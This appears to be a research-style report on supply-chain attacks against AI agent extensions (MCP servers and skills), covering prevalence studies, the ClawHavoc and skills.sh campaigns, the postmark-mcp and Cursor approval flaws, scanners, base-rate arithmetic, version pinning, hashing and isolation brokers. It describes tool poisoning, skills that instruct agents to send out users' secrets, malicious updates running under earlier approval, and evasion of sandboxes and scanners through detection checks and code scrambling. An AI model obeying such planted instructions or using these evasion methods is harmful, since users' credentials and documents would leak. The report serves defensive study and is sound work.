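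An attack can fail even when the tools have the necessary abilities. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of three tools and tried each one ten times in Cursor, with automatic execution on. Data leaked in 36 of the 100 attempts, and nine chains leaked at least once. In a separate test of one chain, the attack failed every time against GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet but succeeded in most attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. Newer models have since replaced these, so the success rates are more dated than the survey of abilities.

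*Exposed by Design* is the main evidence on actual flaws in running servers. Its sole author scanned the internet four times in July 2026, found 640 live MCP servers and ran active tests on 414. Of the tested servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard method for signing in and granting limited access. Some of these required a fixed token or key instead, so not all were open to everyone. In the 21 July scan, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without a credential.

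Even the 91.8% probably overstates the problem. Servers that blocked the researcher's access at the start, for instance with an immediate refusal, were not actively tested, so the sample left out some of the best-protected servers. It also excludes local servers, so it would include the bookkeeper's invoice reader only if that ran remotely.

The tests led to 68 security advisories, each for a flaw that the author had confirmed by hand. In one case, a document-search tool passed the user's words straight into a database query, so a specially worded search returned far more than it should have. The maintainer has since fixed the flaw. The automated modules produced larger counts, including possible command injection on 38 servers, but the author advises readers to treat these as estimates because he has not yet measured how often the modules are wrong. Of the 464 servers he found on 21 July,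 193 were gone three days later.

Neither of these studies reports what share of MCP servers are malicious. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite early work that found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of servers and vulnerabilities in 7.2%, but a suspicious description doesn't prove that a server is malicious.

### What security vendors have counted

Companies that sell scanners have examined larger collections, and their headline figures should be read with the same care. OX Security's *Plug and Pray* report of November 2026 covers 542,207 components (npm and PyPI packages, MCP servers and skills) from July to October. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of flagged MCP servers, and code that runs during installation or loading in 16%. The corresponding figures for flagged skills were 26% and 0%, and 44% of flagged skills contained instructions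 to send data out.

These percentages cover only flagged extensions, so they describe how suspicious extensions attack and don't measure how common they are. Reading the 22% as a share of all MCP servers would be the mistake in the third row of the table above. The report does support the point that many attacks on agents contain no malicious code. OX Security also says that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed, which would mean that most hostile servers did not become malicious through an update, though it may have missed earlier, harmless versions.

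The 1,467 "malicious payloads" in the title of Snyk's February audit (Snyk, 2026) appear to be skills with any flaw, not just malicious ones. Obot's *The New Supply Chain Frontier*, a blog post from another vendor, gives the sample as 3,984 skills, of which 36% had a flaw and 76 were confirmed malicious. The number in the title is 36.8% of that sample, close to the share with a flaw. On these figures, the confirmed malicious rate is 1.9%, about one-nineteenth of what the title implies.

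The largest sample comes from ESET, an antivirus company. Live in the Future reports that ESET had scanned nearly 900,000 skills since March 2026, classed about 25,000 (2.8%) as suspicious and blocked more than 3,000 (0.33%) as malicious. These are ESET's own classifications, but its malicious rate is of the same order as the 0.16% from the behavioural tests. In large, general collections, probably a few skills per thousand are malicious and many more are carelessly written. The rates can be very different in a single marketplace under attack.

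### ClawHavoc

ClawHub is the skill marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In late January 2026, attackers began to fill it with malicious skills that posed as cryptocurrency trading systems, social media managers and other useful tools. The security company Koi uncovered the campaign, which it called ClawHavoc, with help from an OpenClaw agent that one of its researchers had set up to analyse skills (Koi, 2026).

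The skills' documentation included convincing instructions that persuaded people to download and install the malware themselves, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). The technique resembles ClickFix, in which a web page persuades a visitor to run a harmful command that supposedly fixes a problem. One of the programs was Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals rent for about $500 a month to steal credentials, according to SkillSafe's *ClawHavoc*. The attackers sought cryptocurrency wallets, passwords and the keys that programs use to access online services.

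Published counts of the malicious skills run from about 230 to 1,184, mainly because people counted at different times and drew the boundary in different places:

- ThaiCERT's figure of more than 230 covers skills that appeared between 27 January and 1 February, on both ClawHub and the code-hosting site GitHub.
- Koi's first figure is 341, from an audit of 2,857 skills on ClawHub. Intelligibberish's *341 Malicious Skills Found on ClawHub* (2026) reports that 335 of these belonged to a single campaign, so even this count includes six skills from elsewhere.
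- By 16 February, Koi had raised its figure to 824. ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills by then, and the additions included coding agents, PDF tools and fake security scanners.
- The figure of 1,184 comes from Antiy CERT, a Chinese security response team. SkillSafe says that several organisations had confirmed it by March and links the skills to 12 publisher accounts.

None of these figures is a definitive size for ClawHavoc. Koi counted 824 malicious skills on ClawHub in total, and some may not be part of the campaign. There are also fewer attackers than malicious skills, since 12 accounts could publish over a thousand variants.

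The number of malicious skills Koi counted more than doubled in about two weeks, but their share of the marketplace fell from 11.9% (341 of 2,857) to about 7.7% (824 of 10,700). Bitdefender, another security company, found a higher share, about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first few weeks, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group. All three rates are many times those in the general collections. ClawHub was young and small, so a few busy publishers could make up a large part of it.

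### The skills.sh campaign

A snapshot of a marketplace can also miss an attack that hasn't started yet. In the summer of 2026, attackers copied existing skills and published them under nearly identical names on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the copies were harmless at first. Once the download counts had grown, the attackers added instructions telling agents to send them details of the user's computer along with the user's secrets, including cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys for logging in to other machines.

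The primary account is Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. Its researchers wanted more examples of malware for a talk at the Black Hat security conference, so they ran a large batch of skills in a controlled environment. Late on 1 August, they found a family of skills that was collecting credentials and was in contact with working servers that supplied more malicious code. The family was on the registry's trending list at the time, and an Internet Archive capture shows that it had also been trending on 11 July. Defenders spotted other attempts by the same attacker that summer much sooner, one in under two hours and another, on 20 July, within an hour.

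The family's install counter stood at more than 1.7 million. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports Zenity's warning that this is not the number of victims. The counter adds up installs across all the skills in the family, so a person who installed three skills, or one skill on three machines, counts three times. Some installs may have come from automated systems or from the attackers, who gain from a high number. Others date from the harmless period, and those copies became malicious only if they received the later text. Zenity could not say how many people the campaign had harmed.

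The counter is weak evidence about victims, but it does expose a limit of the prevalence studies, which give every listing the same weight. On a registry with tens of thousands of skills, one family of malicious skills barely changes the overall rate, yet if it reaches the trending list it may account for a large share of that week's installs. A user's risk depends on installs as well as listings, and the public counters are too unreliable to weight the listings by installs.

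Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills. It found hundreds of empty packages too, which a survey would have to count as harmless even though someone had reserved their names, apparently for later attacks.

### Why removing a listing does not recall the extension

After Zenity reported the skills, Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them. That protected people who had not yet installed one. Anyone who already had one needed to find it on their own machine and delete it, according to TechRadar.

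Once a skill's folder is on the user's computer, the host can use the skill without contacting the registry again. If the registry deletes the listing, the folder and the user's approval both remain. If the registry keeps only a running total of installs, its operators can't tell which users to warn.

Some registries, such as Skills.rest and skillsmp.com, mostly index code hosted in public GitHub repositories. If they drop a listing, the repository stays online until its owner or GitHub takes it down, and anyone with the address can still install from it. Liu, Chen and colleagues report that all 157 malicious skills had been "removed or de-indexed", but this covers only what new users could find, not the copies in use.

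Delisting a remote MCP server doesn't stop it from working for users who have already configured its address, such as the bookkeeper. The operator can shut the server down for every user at once, which nobody can do with a skill folder. But if the publisher is malicious, the operator is the attacker, so the company hosting the machine has to shut it down. *Exposed by Design* adds that a server that goes offline after a report may return at another address with the same flaw.

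Marketplaces also struggle to remove variants of malicious extensions. On 3 February, ClawHub removed a malicious skill that imitated ClawHub's command-line tool, but Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* found a variant named `clawdhub1` still available, with nearly 100 installations. A host could in principle check each installed extension against a list of withdrawn ones before loading it. To catch `clawdhub1`, the host would have to match extensions by content because the name had changed, and an attacker can change the content too.

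Deleting the folder also doesn't undo what the skill has already done. If it copied the bookkeeper's passwords in July, the attacker can still use them in August. The bookkeeper has to replace every credential the agent could reach and check whether the skill left instructions in the files that the host loads at startup.

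## What checks before loading can and cannot find

An admission check takes place before the invoice reader has handled any real invoices. It can cover the listing, the tool descriptions and the code, and can include a trial on a test machine. *MCP-DPT* considers such checks alongside defences at other positions in an MCP system. It divides the system into six layers with different owners and assesses which of 49 attacks each of 13 existing defences could stop.

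| Layer | What a defence there can act on | Coverage by the 13 defences |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and supply chain | Published packages, names, versions and metadata | High for a few scanners |
| Server | The tool's code, inputs and access rights | Moderate |
| Model | How the model interprets text and chooses tools | Partial |
| Client library (the host's link to servers) | Messages to and from each server | Limited |
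| Host | The tools on offer, the user's permissions and the model's chosen actions | Limited |
| Network connection | The identity of each end and the integrity of messages | Very little, mostly from one gateway |

The researchers rated whether they thought each defence was well placed to detect, block or contain an attack, but did not measure its accuracy. Their ratings are also rough. One table gives ToolHive, a product for deploying MCP servers, no coverage at the registry layer, while another gives it 100%. The paper calls registries under-defended even though some scanners get their best scores there. The ratings safely support only the broad conclusion given earlier, that defences cluster around tools. Five of the 13 defences inspect extensions before they run, and four of those do nothing afterwards.

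A well-placed scanner can still miss most attacks. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two open-source scanners on 120 generated malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. One scanner found four of the 120, according to Help Net Security's *When trusted AI connections turn hostile* (October 2025). The other caught most of the servers with openly harmful code or configuration, but missed deceptive descriptions and manipulative text in prompts and outputs. The counts apply to 2025 versions of the tools, but the difference in detection between code and prose is more lasting because each requires a different method of inspection.

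### Matching patterns and analysing code

The simplest scanners compare an extension's files with a list of known warning signs, such as a command that downloads a script and runs it immediately. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine skill scanners. Five used only fixed rules, one relied on a language model, and three combined the two.

Pattern matching is fast and works well against a malicious publisher who reuses old code. It is weak against tool poisoning, because a hostile instruction in ordinary English may match none of the patterns. It also raises false alarms, for example on legitimate installers.

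Code analysis examines how the parts of a program connect. An analyser can follow the file path that `read_invoice` receives and report that it ends up in a command line, so code analysis is the best of these methods for finding an honest developer's mistakes. It can also catch a hijacked release if the harmful code is in the package itself, but not if it is in a library that the program fetches later. If the tool runs on a remote server, the bookkeeper has no code to analyse.

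### A language model as reviewer

A language model can read the prose that other scanners skip. Given the invoice reader's files, it may flag a password request as unnecessary for a tool that reads PDFs.

The review is more precise if the model has to compare the code with its description. Weibo Zhao, a co-author of the 120-server test, told Help Net Security that scanners should check whether a server's code does what its metadata describes. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for skills. One component lists the abilities in the documentation and another lists those in the code, each as a resource and a level of access, such as "files, read". If the invoice skill's script can send data over the network but SKILL.md mentions only reading PDFs, the system reports a mismatch.

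Guo and colleagues cite a study of 10,240 MCP servers in which about 13% had high-risk operations missing from their descriptions. Some of those descriptions may be out of date, so a mismatch is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove malice.

SkillProbe also checks for skills that are harmless alone but dangerous together. Testing every combination is impractical because a registry of 67,000 skills has more than two billion pairs. The system instead gives each skill standard labels for its abilities and searches for risky links between labels. The list of extensions the bookkeeper has installed together is still available only to the host, not to a registry.

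More than 90% of the popular ClawHub skills that Guo and colleagues tested failed the audit. This probably reflects a strict standard more than widespread malice. A registry that enforced that standard would have to remove most of what its users install.

The reviewing model is open to prompt injection, so a hostile author can try to influence its verdict. Neither this check nor the two before it can catch an instruction that a supplier hides in a later invoice, because all three run before the invoice arrives.

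### Three detectors on the same skills

If these methods observe different things, they should flag different extensions. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ClawHub Security Signals* on 67,453 skills that were public on ClawHub on 31 May 2026. The registry runs three detectors on each skill, then issues an automated verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious.

| Detector | What it observes | Skills flagged | Flagged among the 206 with a "malicious" verdict |
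|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, which combines about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services | Bundled files and web addresses | 5,225 (7.7%) | 150 |
| Static analysis | Patterns in code and text | 4,434 (6.6%) | 26 |
| SkillSpector, from NVIDIA | Instructions and declared abilities, partly with a language model | 32,856 (48.7%) | 14 |

At least one of the three detectors flagged 35,600 skills. For 81.9% of those skills, only one detector raised a flag. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of all skills scanned.

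Part of this disagreement comes from how often each detector raises a flag. SkillSpector flagged almost half of all skills, so the other two could never have matched it, and it accounts for 91% of the skills that only one detector flagged. VirusTotal and static analysis are fairer to compare because they flagged similar numbers. They both flagged 586 skills, more than the roughly 340 expected by chance, but they are still finding largely different problems.

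A flag also means different things depending on the detector. SkillSpector reports risky abilities, and 32.7% of the skills with a clean verdict carry one of its advisories. One such skill openly copies meeting notes to local files using the user's existing login. A VirusTotal flag is closer to a report of suspected malice.

The last column of the table can't be used to measure accuracy. A language model produced almost all the verdicts, there are no human labels to compare them with, and the model's input included the detectors' results. The model also used information about each skill's publisher and the registry's moderation records, which helps explain why 50 of the 206 "malicious" skills had no flag from any detector. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, say these verdicts are not ground truth.

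Simple rules for combining detectors would block too many skills or miss too many malicious ones. Blocking every skill with at least one flag would remove 52.8% of the registry. Blocking only skills with all three flags would catch at most 14 of the 206 skills that the registry itself considers malicious.

### What a formal analysis proves

All of these methods look for signs of trouble, and finding none does not prove that a skill is safe. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, a tool that instead tries to prove that a skill cannot use more access than it declares.

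SkillFortify's analysis covers eight kinds of resource: files, the network, environment variables (settings that often hold passwords), the command line, other skills, the clipboard, the browser and databases. Access to each has one of four levels, ordered NONE < READ < WRITE < ADMIN. The skill's author declares a level for each resource, and SkillFortify infers a level from the skill's files. For example, a web address implies at least READ on the network, and a shell command implies WRITE on the command line. The tool reports a violation wherever the inferred level is higher than the declared level.

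The main theorem concerns skills with no violations. Whenever such a skill runs and uses resource r at some level ℓ, then

ℓ ≤ inferred(r) ≤ declared(r).

The tool checks the second inequality directly. The first depends on the inference never underestimating what the skill does, and most of the assumptions are needed there:

- **The tool has extracted the operation.** An operation that takes shape only while the skill is running is outside the theorem.
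- **The model includes the behaviour.** A misleading name, for instance, is not a use of any of the eight resources.
- **The behaviour follows from the files.** The proof doesn't cover how a language model will interpret the skill's instructions, which excludes much of prompt injection.

The comparison also needs a declaration to check against. Bhardwaj notes that MCP servers declare the format of their tools' inputs but not the access they require.

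SkillFortify can prove that a skill keeps to its declaration, but somebody still has to decide whether the declaration is acceptable. Suppose the invoice skill declares READ for files and WRITE for the command line, and its script posts data to a web address. SkillFortify infers WRITE for the network, where the declared level is NONE, and reports a violation. If the author declares network access, perhaps to look up exchange rates, SkillFortify no longer reports one. The skill could then send the bookkeeper's saved passwords to an attacker without breaking the guarantee, because READ for files doesn't distinguish passwords from invoices.

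One of the paper's other theorems shows that the attacker in its model, who can alter packages and registry entries but cannot forge signatures, is as powerful as any attacker in the same formal setting. This assumes that a correctly built sandbox never fails. Another theorem specifies how a future sandbox must confine a running skill, but SkillFortify does not include a sandbox. A third shows that the tool's solver finds a set of skill versions exactly when some set satisfies the version requirements and the user's limits on access. The last shows that favourable evidence never lowers a skill's trust score. A patient attacker can also collect favourable evidence, so a high score does not prove that a skill is safe.

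Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 skills generated for the purpose, half of them malicious. The tool found 250 of the 270 malicious skills and flagged none of the harmless ones. Pattern matching found all 250, and a further rule that looked for signs of data leaving the machine added none. The tool missed all eight cases in which a public skill took the name of an organisation's private one, because spotting these requires a list of existing names.

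The paper gives conflicting explanations for the absence of false alarms. One passage attributes it to the theorem, while two others attribute it to the test skills and the reporting threshold. The second explanation is right, since an analysis that overestimates access should, if anything, produce more false alarms. The harmless test skills were designed to contain no suspicious behaviour, whereas real harmless skills often run programs and use the network. The test is therefore weak evidence of how many false alarms a registry would get.

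### A trial run in a sandbox

A scanner can also run the extension on an isolated machine and record what happens. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes a commercial product, SandyClaw, that logs the model's actions, network requests, file writes and attempts to read environment variables. Ji and colleagues found that many scanners miss malicious skills once they are disguised. A trial run may still catch them, because a skill that steals passwords has to read the passwords and send them somewhere.

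Ji and colleagues built a tool called SkillDetonate on this principle. An agent carries out the skill's instructions in a sandbox. When the skill reads sensitive data, the tool marks the data and follows it through the model's context, files, running programs and network traffic. If marked data from a password file leaves the machine, that is evidence of theft, however innocent the script looks. Some skills produce new instructions partway through a run, and SkillDetonate passes these back to the agent so that the later stages also run.

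SkillDetonate detected 97% of 150 synthetic attacks, with a false-positive rate of about 2%. It detected 87% of real malicious skills from another collection. The best static scanner found about 99% of those skills in their original form, so a trial run works better alongside static scanning than in place of it.

Trial runs are also slow. They take about two and a half minutes per skill, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*, whereas SkillFortify scanned its 540 skills in about 0.3 seconds. One machine would need about 117 days to run trials on the 67,453 ClawHub skills, but a registry could spread the work over many machines and test only new or changed skills.

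SkillDetonate's main limitation is that it observes only what the agent does during the trial. If the agent skips the harmful instruction, SkillDetonate has nothing to detect. Help Net Security reports that this was the leading reason it missed real skills. The earlier behavioural study of 98,380 skills had a similar problem with code that waited for a condition that never occurred during its 60-second test.

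A trial with ordinary invoices will also miss a command-injection flaw that only a specially crafted file location would trigger. The test files don't include the supplier's hostile PDF, and the test machine may not have the payment tool that a malicious currency converter would misuse. A clean result also doesn't cover versions the publisher releases later.

### How many alerts are true

Even with a detection rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, whether nearly all alerts are correct depends on the base rate, which is the share of skills that are malicious.

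If 1% of 10,000 skills are malicious, a detector with a 97% detection rate and a 2% false positive rate would catch 97 of the 100 malicious skills and miss three. It would also flag 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 97 of the registry's 295 alerts, about one in three, would be correct.

In general, if p is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is

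pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

The table shows the same detector at three base rates, on the assumption that its benchmark results would hold in a real marketplace. That assumption is optimistic given the 87% result on real malicious skills.

| Malicious share of 10,000 skills | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3%, the share with a "malicious" verdict on ClawHub in May 2026 | 29 | 199 | 13% |
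| 1%, the example above | 97 | 198 | 33% |
| 11.9%, the share in Koi's first audit of ClawHub | 1,154 | 176 | 87% |

An alert from the same detector is therefore much more likely to be true during a campaign like ClawHavoc than in a quiet month. At a base rate of 1%, perfect detection would add only three true alerts. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would reduce false alerts from 198 to about 20 and make 83% of all alerts true.

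At the 1% rate, a registry that automatically blocked every skill this detector flagged would remove two benign skills for every malicious one. It would do better to send the flagged skills to human reviewers, who would then examine 295 skills instead of 10,000.

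## Keeping approval tied to the version that was approved

Even if the verdict was correct, the bookkeeper's approval can stay in force after the invoice reader's code changes. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, which lets an attacker change something after a system checks it but before the system relies on the result.

The gap between check and use may last only a fraction of a second in an operating system, so the attacker has to win a race, but with extensions it can last for months and the attacker chooses when to act. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and found that researchers treat such gaps and the threats to MCP as separate subjects, although both depend on whether a checked state still holds. Rashidi also describes a related flaw in Claude Code versions before 1.0.111, which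 could run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project.

### How approval passes from version A to version B

Suppose the bookkeeper approves version A of the invoice reader, and the host's configuration asks for the latest release.

1. The host saves the approval under the extension's name, as "invoice-reader: allowed".
2. The publisher releases version B.
3. The next time the host starts the server, it fetches B.
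4. The host looks up "invoice-reader", finds the saved approval and runs B.

No step compares B with A. If B adds `pay_invoice`, the new tool will at least appear in the tool list. A more careful attacker keeps the name, description and schema of `read_invoice` and changes only the code behind them. The tool still returns the right supplier and amount, but it also sends a copy of the invoice elsewhere. The model reads the same text as before, so a defence that inspects only the model's context can't detect the change. A prompt before each call doesn't reveal it either, because the bookkeeper approves reading an invoice without learning anything about the code that will read it.

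### Two cases from 2025

The code editor Cursor had this flaw until July 2025. A project could include a file that listed MCP servers, each with a name and a command to start it. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes how Cursor asked the user to approve each server once and then tied the approval to the name alone. An attacker with write access to a shared project could add a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it and then replace it with a malicious one. Cursor ran the new command without a prompt every time the colleague opened the project. The researchers, from the security company Check Point, used this to take control of a test victim's machine.

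Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new prompt. This ties approval to the text of the configuration, but not to the program the command fetches. If an entry specifies the latest release of a package, the entry's text stays the same when the package changes.

An attacker used that route in September 2025. The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send email through the company Postmark. According to Koi Security, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every email to an outside address. Postmark said the package was an impersonation and that the company had never published its MCP server on npm. The server's code added the extra address, so it would not have appeared in a log of the agent's tool calls.

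ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the harmful version to 17 September and reports more than 1,643 downloads before the package was removed from npm. The developer deleted the package when Koi got in touch, but ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* warns that existing users were still exposed.

OX Security's figures suggest that most malicious extensions are harmful from the start. But a malicious update reaches people who have already approved the extension, and the publisher can build up users first, as the skills.sh attackers did.

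### Pinning, hashing, signing and provenance

The simplest remedy is to pin a version by naming an exact release in the configuration. A user who had pinned postmark-mcp to 1.0.15 would not have received the harmful line. However, pinning fixes the contents only if the registry stops publishers from replacing a release's files. It also covers only the extension's own package, not the libraries it fetches.

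Hashing ties an approval to the exact contents of the approved files. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). Changing one character of the file produces a different value, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same value. At approval, the host computes hashes of the invoice reader's code and every library installed with it, and stores them with the approval. Before each start, it computes the hashes again and requests a new approval if any have changed. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for code and libraries.

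The tool descriptions need their own hash, because a running server can change what it sends without changing its files. The host also has to run the same copy it hashed, because the files could otherwise change between hashing and launch.

A hash can reveal a change but not who made it. To let the host check that a release came from the publisher, the publisher signs it with a private key, and the host stores the matching public key at installation. A hijacker who has stolen the account's password but not the private key can't produce a release that the host will accept. The host can then accept the publisher's updates without asking the bookkeeper to approve each one, which is convenient but relies heavily on the publisher staying honest.

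An attacker could also offer an old release that has a valid signature and a known flaw. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes version numbers that only go up, so a host that has encountered version 7 of a skill will reject version 6. The design also covers edits by the agent. A loaded skill stays fixed for the session. If the agent tries to edit it, a person or a preset policy must approve the edit, and the edited skill needs verification again before the next session.

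Build provenance is a signed record of which source code and which build system produced a package. If an attacker steals the developer's npm password and uploads a package built on a laptop, the package will lack a valid record from the usual build system. Provenance doesn't help if the attacker changes the source code, because the build system will build the harmful version and sign an accurate record of it.

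A verified publisher identity could have shown users that postmark-mcp did not come from Postmark, but it would not have distinguished version 1.0.16 from 1.0.15, since the same developer released both.

### A certificate that covers every skill

These remedies protect one extension at a time. An agent can also change when somebody adds an extension that nobody approved for it. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, ties the approval to the agent's whole set of skills. The agent holds a certificate, which is a signed document that establishes its identity. The certificate contains a hash of the agent's manifest, a list that gives each skill's identifier, version, content hash and permissions. When the agent requests a credential, a verifier computes the hash of the current manifest and allows access only if

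H(current) = H(certified).

Adding a tool therefore blocks access until a person or an organisation authorises the new set. The manifest leaves out conversations and user preferences, so ordinary use doesn't change the hash. The verifier also checks the certificate's signatures, the limits on what the agent may access, and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. Zhou measured about 97 microseconds for verification in the basic version, so the main burden is authorising changes.

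A toy calculation illustrates the rule. Suppose the invoice reader's code has the fingerprint c = 41, its libraries d = 17 and its tool descriptions t = 63, and that

H = (c + 2d + 3t) mod 97,

where "mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97. The certified value is 264 mod 97 = 70. For a remote version, the host can't read the code or the libraries, so let c = 41 stand for the published name, version and schema, and let d = 0. The certified value is then 230 mod 97 = 36.

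| Change after approval | New fingerprint | Certified H | Current H | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local: a harmful line in the code | c = 58 | 70 | 87 | Refused |
| Local: a security fix in the code | c = 30 | 70 | 59 | Refused |
| Local: a new version of a library | d = 22 | 70 | 80 | Refused |
| Local: a reworded tool description | t = 20 | 70 | 38 | Refused |
| Remote: a reworded tool description | t = 20 | 36 | 4 | Refused |
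| Remote: harmful new code on the server | None that the host can read | 36 | 36 | Allowed |

An attacker could easily find other fingerprints that give a remainder of 70, but SHA-256 makes finding such a match impractical. Otherwise the real rule behaves the same way, refusing both the security fix and the attack while allowing the remote server's new behaviour. Zhou's design hashes the source code of open-source tools, but only the name, version and interface schema of closed ones. Zhou doesn't list the tool's description separately, so implementers worried about tool poisoning should add it.

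### A test on seven agent frameworks

Kan and colleagues tested what happens without such a rule. They used seven programs for running agents, including Gemini CLI, Codex CLI and Claude Code, and wrote two versions of a tool that tidies up formatted text. Version A did only that, while Version B also carried out one of three unauthorised actions: sending a planted credential file to a test receiver, placing an order through a test service, or overwriting a research note.

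The researchers put the harmful part in a tool's first version or in an update. It acted directly in the tool's code or through an instruction in the tool's description for the model to make an extra call. They also added a scanner that reviewed each tool before its first use but did not review updates. Each cell of the table covers 2,100 planned attempts, all with the model GLM-5.3-Flash.

| When the harmful part arrived | Success through the tool's code | Success through the description |
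|---|---|---|
| In the first version | 0% | 2.9% |
| In an update | 99.9% | 20.2% |

The paper's text rounds the 99.9% up to 100%. Its headline figure of 97.6% appears to include more runs with Qwen and DeepSeek models. In the main test, the agents still delivered the tidied text 99.6% of the time, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

The low figures in the first row are mostly due to the added scanner, which none of the frameworks includes by default. The 99.9% is less surprising given that code running with the user's rights does what its author wrote, whatever the model decides. The description attack depended on the model making the extra call, which it did in 297 of 300 attempts under Claude Code and never under OpenCode, although both ran the same model.

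All seven frameworks ran the changed code under the existing approval. Some required confirmation of individual calls, which the test setup supplied, but none checked the code again. The researchers installed the updates themselves through each framework's loading mechanism, so the test doesn't measure how often real users receive updates without noticing.

### Sorting harmful updates from honest ones

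If every update needs a new approval, the bookkeeper will soon approve updates without checking them. An automatic filter could let routine updates through and hold back the rest. Kan and colleagues tried three kinds of filter.

The first scored how much a file had changed, with higher scores for bigger changes. Forty legitimate updates scored from 1 to 221, and the three attacks scored 145, 156 and 233. A cut-off low enough to stop all three attacks also stopped 22 of the 40 legitimate updates, including every one that added a feature. A cut-off high enough to admit all 40 stopped only one attack. The size of a change is a poor guide to its harm, and the harmful change in postmark-mcp was only one added line.

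The second was a scanner that used a language model to review the code. It rejected 98.3% of the harmful updates when the code was readable, and 6.7% after the researchers scrambled the code with a tool called PyArmor. With the scrambled code, the attack succeeded in 85% of attempts.

Two other scanners did no better at telling harmful updates from legitimate ones. SkillFortify, the formal analyser described earlier, rejected every readable package and accepted every scrambled one, while SkillSpector did the opposite. Each scanner's verdict depended only on whether the code was scrambled, so it did not separate the three harmful packages from the 20 legitimate ones. A host could refuse all scrambled code, which seems sensible for a tool that reads invoices, but this would exclude publishers who scramble code to protect their work.

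The third was a trial run in a sandbox. It raised an alert on all 30 runs of harmful versions and none of the 30 runs of harmless ones, even when the code was scrambled. The researchers then wrote a version that checked for a sign of their sandbox and skipped the harmful action if it found one. This version passed all ten trials but carried out the harmful action in all ten ordinary runs. In a separate test with long documents, trial runs averaged 113 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for an earlier set of code reviews.

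### When the publisher signs a hostile release

A signature can also be valid on a release that the publisher built to steal data. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, with an example close to the invoice reader. A tool sends scanned documents to an outside text-recognition service. In one call it handles a salary sheet, which the service should never receive. In a later call it sends the service an invoice, and hidden code adds the salary sheet from memory. The publisher's signature is valid, the files match the signed release and the destination is on the approved list.

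The researchers ran this attack against MCPGuard-Dynamic, a tool from Meta that limits which files and destinations an MCP server can reach. It blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted destination, but the salary sheet got through in every trial under all seven configurations. MCPGuard-Dynamic worked as designed, because it restricts where a program can send data but not which documents the data comes from.

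Aun and colleagues' remedy is to keep the salary sheet away from any copy of the tool that can reach the outside service:

1. The organisation labels its documents and decides which labels each destination may receive. The recognition service may receive "finance" documents, and the agent may receive both "finance" and "HR".
2. The host starts the tool in a clean process that never receives user data.
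3. For each call, a trusted program called the broker groups the destinations by what they may receive, and makes a fresh copy of the clean process for each group.
4. The copy that serves the recognition service gets the invoice, but only the name of the salary sheet. The broker delivers this copy's requests to the service.
5. The copy that serves the agent gets both documents. If it tries to contact the service, the broker compares the request with the one already delivered and doesn't send it.
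6. The broker destroys each copy when its work is done.

The hidden code still runs, but the only copy of the tool that can reach the service does not have the salary sheet. A difference between the two copies' requests can also be evidence against the publisher. If a tool needs to remember something between calls, the broker stores it with a label based on the data that copy had received.

The researchers prove that what a destination receives can't depend on the contents of documents it isn't allowed to have. The proof rests on five assumptions:

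- Each copy can communicate only through the broker, and the timing of messages doesn't count as communication.
- The clean process contains no user data.
- The operating system's core, the broker, the labels and the signature check are all correct.
- File names and the other details of a call are public.
- A reply from a destination may contain anything that the destination was ever allowed to receive.

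A sixth assumption, about clocks and random numbers, matters only for the evidence. The assumption about file names is easy to break, because a name like "redundancies-march.pdf" would reach every copy.

The experiments used 51 attack cases, each run three times, with planted strings that revealed any leak.

| Defence | Runs that leaked data, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature and stored publisher key | 114 (74.5%) |
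| The same, with labels on the tool's replies | 108 (70.6%) |
| The same, with limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| The same, with a fresh process for each call | 15 (9.8%) |
| The broker, with one copy holding all the documents | 9 (5.9%) |
| The broker, with separate copies | 0 |

The researchers wrote these attacks themselves, so the zero is weaker evidence than the proof, but the comparison between rows is still informative. A fresh process for each call clears any data the tool kept from earlier calls, but a single call can still mix two documents. Separate copies prevent this mixing as well.

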